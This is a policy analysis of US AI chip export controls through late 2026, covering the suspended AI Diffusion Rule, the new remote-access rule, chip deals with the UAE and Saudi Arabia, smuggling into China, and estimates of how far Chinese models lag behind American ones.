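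*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier and returned on 23 November. The scandal may have affected when BIS released the rule. It probably had less influence on the contents, since lawyers had been expecting a rule on remote access for months and BIS could hardly have written this one in a week. Morrison Foerster mentions public attention to chip smuggling and predictions of close scrutiny by Congress as broader background. The firm also writes that some parts of the rule surprised the industry.

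BIS again wrote the rule without formally asking for comments first. The new rule applied at once, while the earlier one had given companies four months to comply. The exceptions were existing data centers, which got 90 days, and certain shipments already on their way, which got 30. Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027. BIS has since published answers to common questions and instructions for the reports that American companies' suppliers must file, and warned that the instructions may change.

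Members of Congress have tried to write some of these controls into law, so that a later administration could not suspend them by press release. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control the use of American chips over a network. BIS wrote the November rule without that explicit power, which may be one reason it regulated the chips and not their rental. If a court found that BIS had exceeded its authority, such an act would provide the authority it lacked.

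Two other bills dealt with shipments. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. This would help BIS more with smuggling than with renting, since a rented chip stays where its owner put it. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their products to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. BIS adopted a weaker form of this requirement in its January 2026 rule, which made exporters show that American customers would not have to wait.

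In June 2026, a member of the House proposed an amendment on semiconductor controls (House Rules Committee, 2026). It includes a statement that these controls have been "a bipartisan priority across multiple administrations" and that the United States should continue to update them. Such a statement expresses the opinion of Congress but does not require BIS to act. Any of these proposals that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

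## Where have the chips and the training gone since the rule was dropped?

The US government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody can measure its effect directly. The closest evidence is what happened without it. From May 2025 to November 2026, a company in India, Malaysia or Switzerland could order as many advanced chips as it could pay for, as long as it had no Chinese owner. If some of these companies trained frontier models, that would suggest the caps could have stopped them, but if none did, something other than US export policy was probably holding them back.

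This comparison has several weaknesses. A large data center can take two years or more to plan and build, so many projects that began after the suspension are unfinished. Buyers also knew the Commerce Department had promised a replacement rule, which may have led some to hurry and others to wait. The countries with the most money to spend, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, still needed licences under the 2023 controls. In 2026, a war with Iran disrupted construction in the Gulf.

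### Promises and licences in the Gulf

Two days after the department announced that it would drop the rule, Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus, the largest such project outside the United States, which would start with a 1-gigawatt data center. G42, which had given up its Chinese partners in 2024, would lead a group of Emirati and American investors. The first gigawatt became Stargate UAE, which G42 agreed to build and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate.

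Reuters reported the same month that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle the rest. According to the White House, the UAE also promised to strengthen its rules against smuggling and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In Saudi Arabia, the new state-backed AI company Humain ordered 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300s and said it would buy several hundred thousand chips over five years.

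The licences came more slowly. Microsoft received new ones for the UAE in September 2025. On 19 November the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). It attached security and reporting requirements to the approvals but published few details of them.

A GB300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000, 3.8 times that of an H100. If all the chips in the agreements were GB300s, their number can be converted to H100-equivalents and compared with the country allocation of 50,000 for 2025 to 2027.

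| Purchase | GB300s | H100-equivalents | Multiple of one country's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first order, May 2025 | 18,000 | 68,000 | 1.4 |
| Licence for G42 or Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 133,000 | 2.7 |
| G42's planned share for one year | 100,000 | 379,000 | 7.6 |
| The UAE's planned total for one year | 500,000 | 1.9 million | 38 |

The November licences were much closer to the Biden administration's plans than the May announcements. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a national validated end user (VEU) hold 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026 and 170,000 from April. If G42 had won that status and owned few other chips in the UAE, it could have bought nearly as many as the November licences allowed. But it would also have needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model with them.

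TPP overstates the training capacity of these purchases because the GB300 scores highest on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly to run finished models. On the 16-bit numbers common in training, a GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. G42's 35,000 GB300s would therefore match about 88,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 33 days at 40 percent of full speed. OpenAI had far more computing power in 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, with roughly half used for research and training, according to an estimate in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI.

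BIS went much further in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows the Emirati government, G42 and its affiliate Core42 to receive AI chips without a licence. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI can do the same. The rule does not limit the number of chips, where these companies may train models or how large the models may be. BIS cited the UAE's military cooperation and improved export controls as reasons for the change. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects it to the country's growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

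Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence or BIS's approval. G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or successfully apply to keep it. BIS did not define what becoming a US company would involve. BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

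### What is running by late 2026

Much less computing capacity is running than the governments announced. In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were not yet operating, and G42 expected them to start by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). If each GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 of them. That would be a large cluster, but 200 megawatts is only 4 percent of the power planned for the campus.

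The war has also reportedly changed the design. In March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and customers still had disrupted service six months later. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed its location next to an air base used by American forces. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Emirati planners now want a network of smaller sites, some of them underground and protected by air defences. Reuters relied on six unnamed sources and could not establish whether the government had approved the plan.

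Several small sites could serve customers almost as well as one campus, but they would be worse for training a very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and longer distances slow that exchange. BIS's security terms for VEUs covered guards, alarms and disloyal staff, but not missile attacks.

Electricity is another difficulty. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The evidence on Saudi Arabia is thinner. A promotional article, *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (IT Business Net, 2026), puts the kingdom's capacity at 467 megawatts and contrasts this with the gigawatts announced publicly.

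### The American AI Exports Program

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order to promote AI sales more generally. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program, through which groups of American companies can propose packages for foreign buyers. Each package must include chips and data-center equipment, data services, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but the sellers still have to obtain any export licences they need.

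The program is meant to make other countries depend on American AI, as the Biden administration also hoped they would, but it offers them help to buy more instead of limiting how much they can buy. A ministry that accepts a complete package may also have less reason to pay for its own model.

The program had little to do with the largest purchases. In late October 2025, five months after the Abu Dhabi announcement, the department was still asking companies how the packages should work. BIS based its July 2026 rule for the UAE on the May 2025 agreement and did not mention the program. So far, the US has opened its biggest new market through a deal with one government, much as the Biden administration did with G42 in 2024.

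### How the world's computing power is divided

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs records and domestic production figures, that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. About 10 percent ended up in China, including chips made by Chinese companies. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, including the 18 listed allies, such as Japan and Britain.

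The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the same shares apply, countries other than the United States and China had about 3.6 million of them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated 50,000 to each of about 150 Tier 2 countries over three years, or 7.5 million in total, before counting small orders or VEUs. The combined caps were therefore far above what Tier 2 countries were buying. They would have restricted a few countries with very large projects, such as Malaysia and the UAE, and hardly affected most others.

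Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chip sellers don't publish customer lists, so Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that four or five buyers account for about half of its data-center revenue. It divides that revenue using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what each company spent on buildings and equipment. The error for any one company could be large, but probably not large enough to erase the five companies' combined lead.

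Estimates of China's share vary with what researchers count. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The customs-based estimate of 10 percent counts chips located in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds computing power that Chinese companies use through foreign clouds, and puts the share at about an eighth. The Federal Reserve (2026), working from Epoch AI's data, treats the figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because the data cover only part of China's computing infrastructure and China discloses little about it.

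Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in the country. Epoch AI added up alleged diversions of chips from legal trade and separately estimated sales on the Chinese black market. The two results overlap, which is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about how many cases go undetected.

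Some of those chips seem to have passed through Malaysia. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently, so the gap is not proof of smuggling, but it is hard to explain so large a difference by classification alone.

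Beijing has slowed imports of chips that Washington allowed China to buy. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), that is twelve times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to India. Moving them to the mainland would increase China's stock by roughly 30 percent, if Epoch AI's middle estimate is right.

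### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it. Chinese companies have rented chips on a large scale in Southeast Asia. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centers there, on Nvidia chips they could not legally import into China. DeepSeek, which had built up its own stock of chips, still trained mainly in China.

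The Wall Street Journal has reported the size of two of these arrangements. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025, and the Shanghai company INF Tech arranged to use them. In March 2026 the newspaper reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Those would equal about 82,000 H100s by TPP, more than Malaysia's allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule and over 100 times the level at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence.

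The legal position was different if the Chinese company secretly owned the chips. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the nonprofit C4ADS, found possible links to China in the company's ownership. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is Chinese, it has needed a licence for advanced chips since November 2023, wherever it put them. US officials were investigating Megaspeed when BIS issued the November 2026 rule, but BIS did not mention the company. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) criticizes BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence for the five places it listed.

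Nobody has a reliable total for how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 were available to rent. It starts with all sales and subtracts chips sold to China, to companies without a cloud business, and to data centers set aside for American AI developers. The result is the size of the whole rental market. Calculating the Chinese share would require customer lists that cloud companies keep private.

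The AI Diffusion Rule's caps on chips for Malaysia would have left fewer available for these rentals. But the rule's terms on renting mainly concerned training runs above 10^26 operations, and smaller runs may have been enough for many Chinese models.

### Has anyone else trained a frontier model?

No developer based in a Tier 2 country appears to have trained a frontier model. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models as of August 2026, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used in frontier training. Even the listed allies have only a small share. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey, likewise treats these two countries as the only producers of the most capable models.

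Such lists generally record where a developer is based. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), for example, counts a model under the home country of its main organization. It would count a model that ByteDance trained in Malaysia as Chinese and one that an American company trained in Abu Dhabi as American, although no company has announced a frontier run in Abu Dhabi.

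Some developers in Tier 2 have published enough about their models to estimate how many operations the training took. BIS's formula, 6 × N × D, gives these results.

| Model | Developer | Weights used at a time | Text fragments | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public universities and supercomputing center | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| K2-V2 (2025) | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, UAE | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 |
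| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Sarvam 105B (2026) | Sarvam AI, India | about 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7 × 10^23 |

The largest of these runs used about 6 percent of the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 80 times as many as Apertus. The gap was probably wider by late 2026, since the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

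Other countries are harder to classify. Israel's AI21 Labs has trained its large Jamba models from scratch but has not published how much text it used. In Saudi Arabia, Humain offers ALLaM, an Arabic model with 34 billion weights. Singapore's national programme adapts models from Google and Alibaba to Southeast Asian languages, which takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. These models are useful to people whose languages the leading developers neglect, and most of their makers never set out to compete with OpenAI.

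### Chips, money, power and people

American limits on chips do not explain the Swiss and Indian results. The Swiss team trained Apertus on about 4,000 of Nvidia's GH200s, which are similar in speed to H100s. That is less than a tenth of what the rule would have allowed Switzerland. Sarvam had access to about 4,000 H100s through an Indian government programme that had collected some 38,000 AI chips of various kinds for the whole country. Both countries could have bought many more in 2025 and 2026 without US approval.

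Apertus also used nearly twice as many training operations as DeepSeek's V3 but was a much weaker model. This was partly because the Swiss team left out text whose owners had objected to its use and put effort into covering many languages. DeepSeek had also spent years developing methods to get more from each operation, which a university group with a new cluster could not copy quickly.

A shortage of researchers is only part of the explanation. Stanford HAI reports that Switzerland and Singapore, both in Tier 2, lead the world in AI researchers per person. But a small country can have a high ratio and still not have even a few hundred people who have worked on very large training runs. Most of the companies that can offer such work and pay for it are American or Chinese.

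Money is a more general obstacle. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of frontier training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At the middle of that range, a government that could just afford a frontier model in 2025 would need more than seven times as much in 2027. An established developer can cover part of this with customer revenue, but a new one has to persuade investors or taxpayers to keep funding it before it has many users. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries secure the ability to run models on their own terms and give up on matching the leaders in training.

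The Gulf states are the main exception, since they have money and can build power plants. American licences did limit them in 2025, when G42 waited six months after the Abu Dhabi announcement for permission to buy 35,000 chips. G42 has not needed permission since July 2026, and the more obvious limits are now construction, electricity and the danger of attack. The Emiratis have also chosen a different business. G42's chief executive talks about exporting AI services from the new campus, and MGX can profit from frontier models through its stakes in American developers.

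The AI Diffusion Rule would have mattered most for Abu Dhabi's later plans. At 2 kilowatts a chip, a gigawatt would power about 500,000 GB300s, equal to 1.25 million H100s at 16-bit precision. Under the 7 percent limit, a single American cloud company could have owned them all only if it had about 18 million H100-equivalents in total, almost as many as the whole world had in May 2026. Several companies would have had to share the campus, and none of them could have trained a controlled model there without BIS's permission.

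## Can limits on chips keep foreign developers from the frontier?

A government that limits chips to keep foreign developers from the frontier is making six assumptions:

1. Training a frontier model takes chips whose supply the government controls.
2. Buyers cannot get enough comparable chips elsewhere.
3. Developers cannot make up for missing chips with more efficient methods.
4. Nobody publishes the weights of an equally good model.
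5. Allied governments cooperate.
6. The next administration keeps the policy.

If one of these is only partly true, the policy may still delay foreign developers without shutting them out. The AI Diffusion Rule ended too soon to test any of them. China is a better test because the United States has restricted exports of AI chips there since October 2022.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

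Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models 4 to 9 months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

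p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI estimates ability and difficulty from thousands of results and puts them on a scale where each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. At those scores, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

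CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is more reliable because the agency committed to its tests in advance and kept some of them private, so developers could not prepare for those.

Two Chinese models came closer to the frontier that summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, released in June by the Beijing company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, comparable to an OpenAI model from the previous December. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of website design and coding, prompting headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at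 hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Estimates from autumn 2026 still disagree about how far Chinese models lag. Mozilla put the gap for open-weight models at four months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and American efforts to stop Chinese companies from copying model outputs.

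The same month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP wrote that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Their main example was a new Zhipu model that could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to six months, so the example is better evidence that a six-month lead gives defenders little time than that the lead has disappeared.

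Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg's analysts measured 6 percent in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. These percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's May results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a private programming test DeepSeek scored only 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

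### How much of the gap comes from chips?

None of these measurements separates the effect of export controls from the effects of other factors. The most obvious of these is money, since Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Chinese state funding narrows that gap by an unknown amount.

A chip shortage could be large enough to explain the gap, according to a rough calculation. Epoch AI estimates that about seven times as much AI computing power has ended up in the United States as in China. The computing power used to train notable models grows about 3.3-fold a year. If performance depended only on computing power, Chinese developers would be about 20 months behind, the time it takes training runs to grow sevenfold at that rate.

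But a developer that falls behind on chips can still use the latest methods. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that they reach both countries at the same time. The expected gap would then be:

ln 7 ÷ (ln 3.3 + ln 3) = 0.85 years, or about 10 months

Most measured gaps are shorter than that. Chinese developers are probably making up some of the difference by renting chips abroad and training on American models' answers. The calculation cannot show how much of the shortage comes from export controls, because companies with so much less private money would have bought fewer chips anyway.

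The answer also depends on where one thinks China would be without controls. The gap between the US and China did not clearly widen after Washington tightened them in 2023. Critics can take this as a sign of failure, and supporters can reply that China would otherwise have caught up, since the data fit both readings.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites evidence that appears stronger, a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But a company may spend more because it has lost a supplier, and the study did not measure whether AI models improved. It is better evidence of China's efforts to replace foreign technology than of how a lack of chips affects DeepSeek.

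Chinese developers have also had several partial substitutes, so their chip shortage is less severe than one would expect from the written controls. Huawei could not make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, but companies could rent or smuggle American chips, or buy weaker versions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $25,000 each, that would be some 6,400 chips, roughly three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, the model behind its best-known release.

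### What did DeepSeek's January 2025 release show?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. DeepSeek had finished most of the work in 2024, and the rule did not require companies to comply until May, so despite the timing, R1's release does not show that the rule failed.

R1 tested the earlier controls, particularly their main loophole. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that these were legal exports. Because the H800 kept most of the H100's computing power, R1 shows little about what DeepSeek could have done if the controls had blocked such chips from the start.

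R1 showed how small a cluster could produce a very good model. A run with 2,048 chips is far too small for the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule to have stopped. An Indonesian company could have bought 1,700 chips in one year without a licence and the rest the following January. It could have had many more with a share of its country's allocation.

DeepSeek used several known techniques to get the most from its cluster. V3 uses only a small part of its 671 billion weights at a time, and DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers to save time. Grogan (2026) writes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that DeepSeek trained V3 on about 22 fragments of text per weight, close to the ratio of 20 that earlier research had found most efficient.

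Grogan takes the reported training cost of less than $6 million to refute the idea that frontier models must be expensive. That figure is DeepSeek's estimate of what it would cost to rent chips for the final training of V3. It leaves out staff, failed experiments and the research DeepSeek did to find techniques that worked. A newcomer with the same 2,048 chips would have lacked all of that, at least until DeepSeek published its methods.

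R1 also did not take the lead. OpenAI had already announced o3 in December 2024, and Epoch AI's index later scored o3 at 147 and R1 at 139. Gomes concludes from R1 that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models from emerging. This is correct, but a government that wanted only to stay several months ahead could still find the controls useful.

### More efficient training helps the leaders too

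Epoch AI's estimates show how loosely training operations and performance have been connected since then.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training operations | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
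| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

DeepSeek beat the original GPT-4 less than two years later, with a fifth of the training operations. It also matched Grok 3, which had used nearly 90 times as many operations as DeepSeek. Epoch AI considers its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if they are far off, the gap in training operations between these models and the Chinese ones would still be wide.

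If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI's flagship model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold. The rule's control on model weights and its ban on training outside Tier 1 would not have applied, so OpenAI could have trained the model in Malaysia without BIS's permission.

Still, efficient methods have not put Chinese developers ahead of American ones. A method that lets DeepSeek do more with 2,000 chips can also let OpenAI do more with 200,000. New methods reduce the cost of matching last year's models, but the leading developers can also use them to move further ahead.

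Gains in training efficiency weaken chip controls most when the aim is to stop others from reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability. If training a model that can help someone make a biological weapon takes 10^26 operations this year, a threefold yearly improvement in efficiency would cut that to about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A government would have to lower its chip limits just as quickly to keep such models out of reach, but the AI Diffusion Rule would have raised them.

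Chinese developers can also save computing power by training on the answers of American models. The two House committees report that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect such answers. Limits on chip sales don't prevent this copying, but relying on it makes the developers partly dependent on the American frontier, because they can copy only what already exists.

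Early in 2025, Caputo predicted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the number of frontier developers would grow. He argued that developers were running short of good text, since the largest models already used about 15 trillion tokens out of a world stock of perhaps 300 trillion, and that they would turn to reasoning and other methods that depended less on scale. Controls focused on a few companies with huge computing clusters would then miss many important developers.

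The prediction has come true mainly in China. In November 2025, CAISI noted that more Chinese companies were producing models at the domestic frontier. No developer in a Tier 2 country has joined them, even though most of these countries could buy chips freely. Using reasoning methods well evidently still takes a lot of computing power, skilled people or both.

### Published weights spread the result

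A country that cannot train a good model can often download an open-weight one. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Running frontier models still takes chips, but far fewer than training them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill the memory of 35 H100s, and answering questions takes some extra memory. One year's small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule would have supplied enough chips to run dozens of copies.

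The rule could therefore have delayed foreign developers without keeping their governments from using models that were nearly as capable. It also raised its threshold for controlling closed weights when someone published a stronger open model. But downloading a model does not enable a country to train the next one. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, countries that depended on them would fall behind within months.

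Chinese companies might stop publishing their model weights. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Until now, the companies have had good reason to publish, since many foreign customers would hesitate to send their data to servers in China. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

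American controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish. Jin and colleagues measured how often programmers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to modify them. Around major American policy decisions, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also focused more on running models cheaply and on weaker hardware.

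Jin and colleagues claim only an association. China had promoted open-source software since at least 2015, and interest in language models was growing quickly for other reasons. Their results are consistent with controls pushing Chinese developers towards openness and efficiency, but they might have moved that way anyway.

### Allies and changes of government

Few companies make the equipment needed for AI chips, but they are not all American. Belfield (2024) compares them with suppliers of nuclear technology in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

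The United States could use its foreign direct product rule to control Nvidia chips made in Taiwan without much help from allies, but it needed more help to stop China from making its own chips. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, which showed that close allies would join a policy aimed at China. The AI Diffusion Rule also limited friendly countries, which they had not agreed to, and the European Commission objected within hours.

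Belfield's proposal relies more on consent. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could import advanced chips if they regulated their frontier developers and accepted international inspections. India or Brazil could join by meeting published conditions. BIS let individual companies qualify similarly, but it chose the favoured countries itself and gave other countries no clear way to join that group.

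American policy has been steadier towards China than towards the rest of the world. Three successive administrations have restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, counting Trump's first-term measures against Huawei. But important details have changed often. Trump restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then opened the way for the much stronger H200 in January 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it.

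Such reversals damage chip controls more than they damage many other policies, because a government cannot easily recover chips it has already allowed a buyer to import. A one-year gap in enforcement could let a developer buy enough chips for several years of work. A company planning a data center also has to guess what the rules will be when the center opens, perhaps under a different president or Congress.

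### Who was left for the rule to stop?

The AI Diffusion Rule could not have removed any developer from the frontier when BIS issued it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were American and could build clusters of any size at home. France's Mistral, the best-known developer in an allied country, faced almost no limits. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading Chinese developers had been under tighter restrictions since 2022, and the rule added little beyond conditions on renting chips abroad.

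Stanford's AI Index counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, according to Caixin Global (2026). The field already appeared concentrated in these two countries, so a plan to reduce the number of frontier developers would have to focus almost entirely on companies there.

That left possible newcomers, such as a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi or a large Indian conglomerate. It is easier to stop a company from building a large cluster than to make it give one up, so it made some sense to act before any such company reached the frontier. But even without the caps, no such company trained a frontier model in the following two years, so the caps would have affected the number of developers only later, if at all.

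### The case for fewer foreign developers

Belfield gives one of the fullest arguments for concentrating frontier training in a few closely supervised places. He proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies form a joint project that would gradually take over the largest training runs. He expects this project to be safer, more secure and less adversarial than a contest between separate companies or countries.

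The argument about racing, that a developer with fewer rivals can spend more time on safety, is plausible, but neither Belfield's paper nor experience with the AI Diffusion Rule tests it directly. The rule would also have left the most intense competition unchanged, because OpenAI would have had the same reasons to hurry ahead of Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek whether or not an Emirati company joined them.

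Each additional developer also brings a risk of theft. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company was meeting the third of RAND's five security levels for AI developers, so none could be expected to keep out criminal groups, let alone a capable state. Fewer developers would mean fewer targets for thieves, but each one would be more valuable, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Belfield also argues that governments can supervise developers more easily when there are few of them. Because frontier training needs so much money, electricity and hardware, he expects that governments will be able to focus on five to ten very large companies. The concentration of frontier training in a few companies is well documented, but his argument depends on scale continuing to drive progress, and he writes that large improvements in algorithms would weaken it considerably.

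Even then, having few developers is useful only if someone supervises them. The AI Diffusion Rule set security terms for copies of models abroad and for companies that wanted special status. It did not require American developers to prove that a new model was safe before training or releasing it, so it could have reduced the number of future developers while leaving the rest free to take the same risks.

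### The case against

Critics worry about what the remaining developers, and the governments behind them, would do with their power. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier models. Gomes, using data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gives shares that add up to the same figure. Those data cover only 10 to 20 percent of China's capacity, so the exact split is uncertain, but no third country comes close to the top two in any of the sources.

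In June 2026, the American order against Anthropic cut off customers in allied countries without warning, which showed the danger of depending on another country's models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such models are becoming part of national cyber defence. They add that the danger is mostly in the future, because attackers still usually get in through basic failures like old software and weak passwords.

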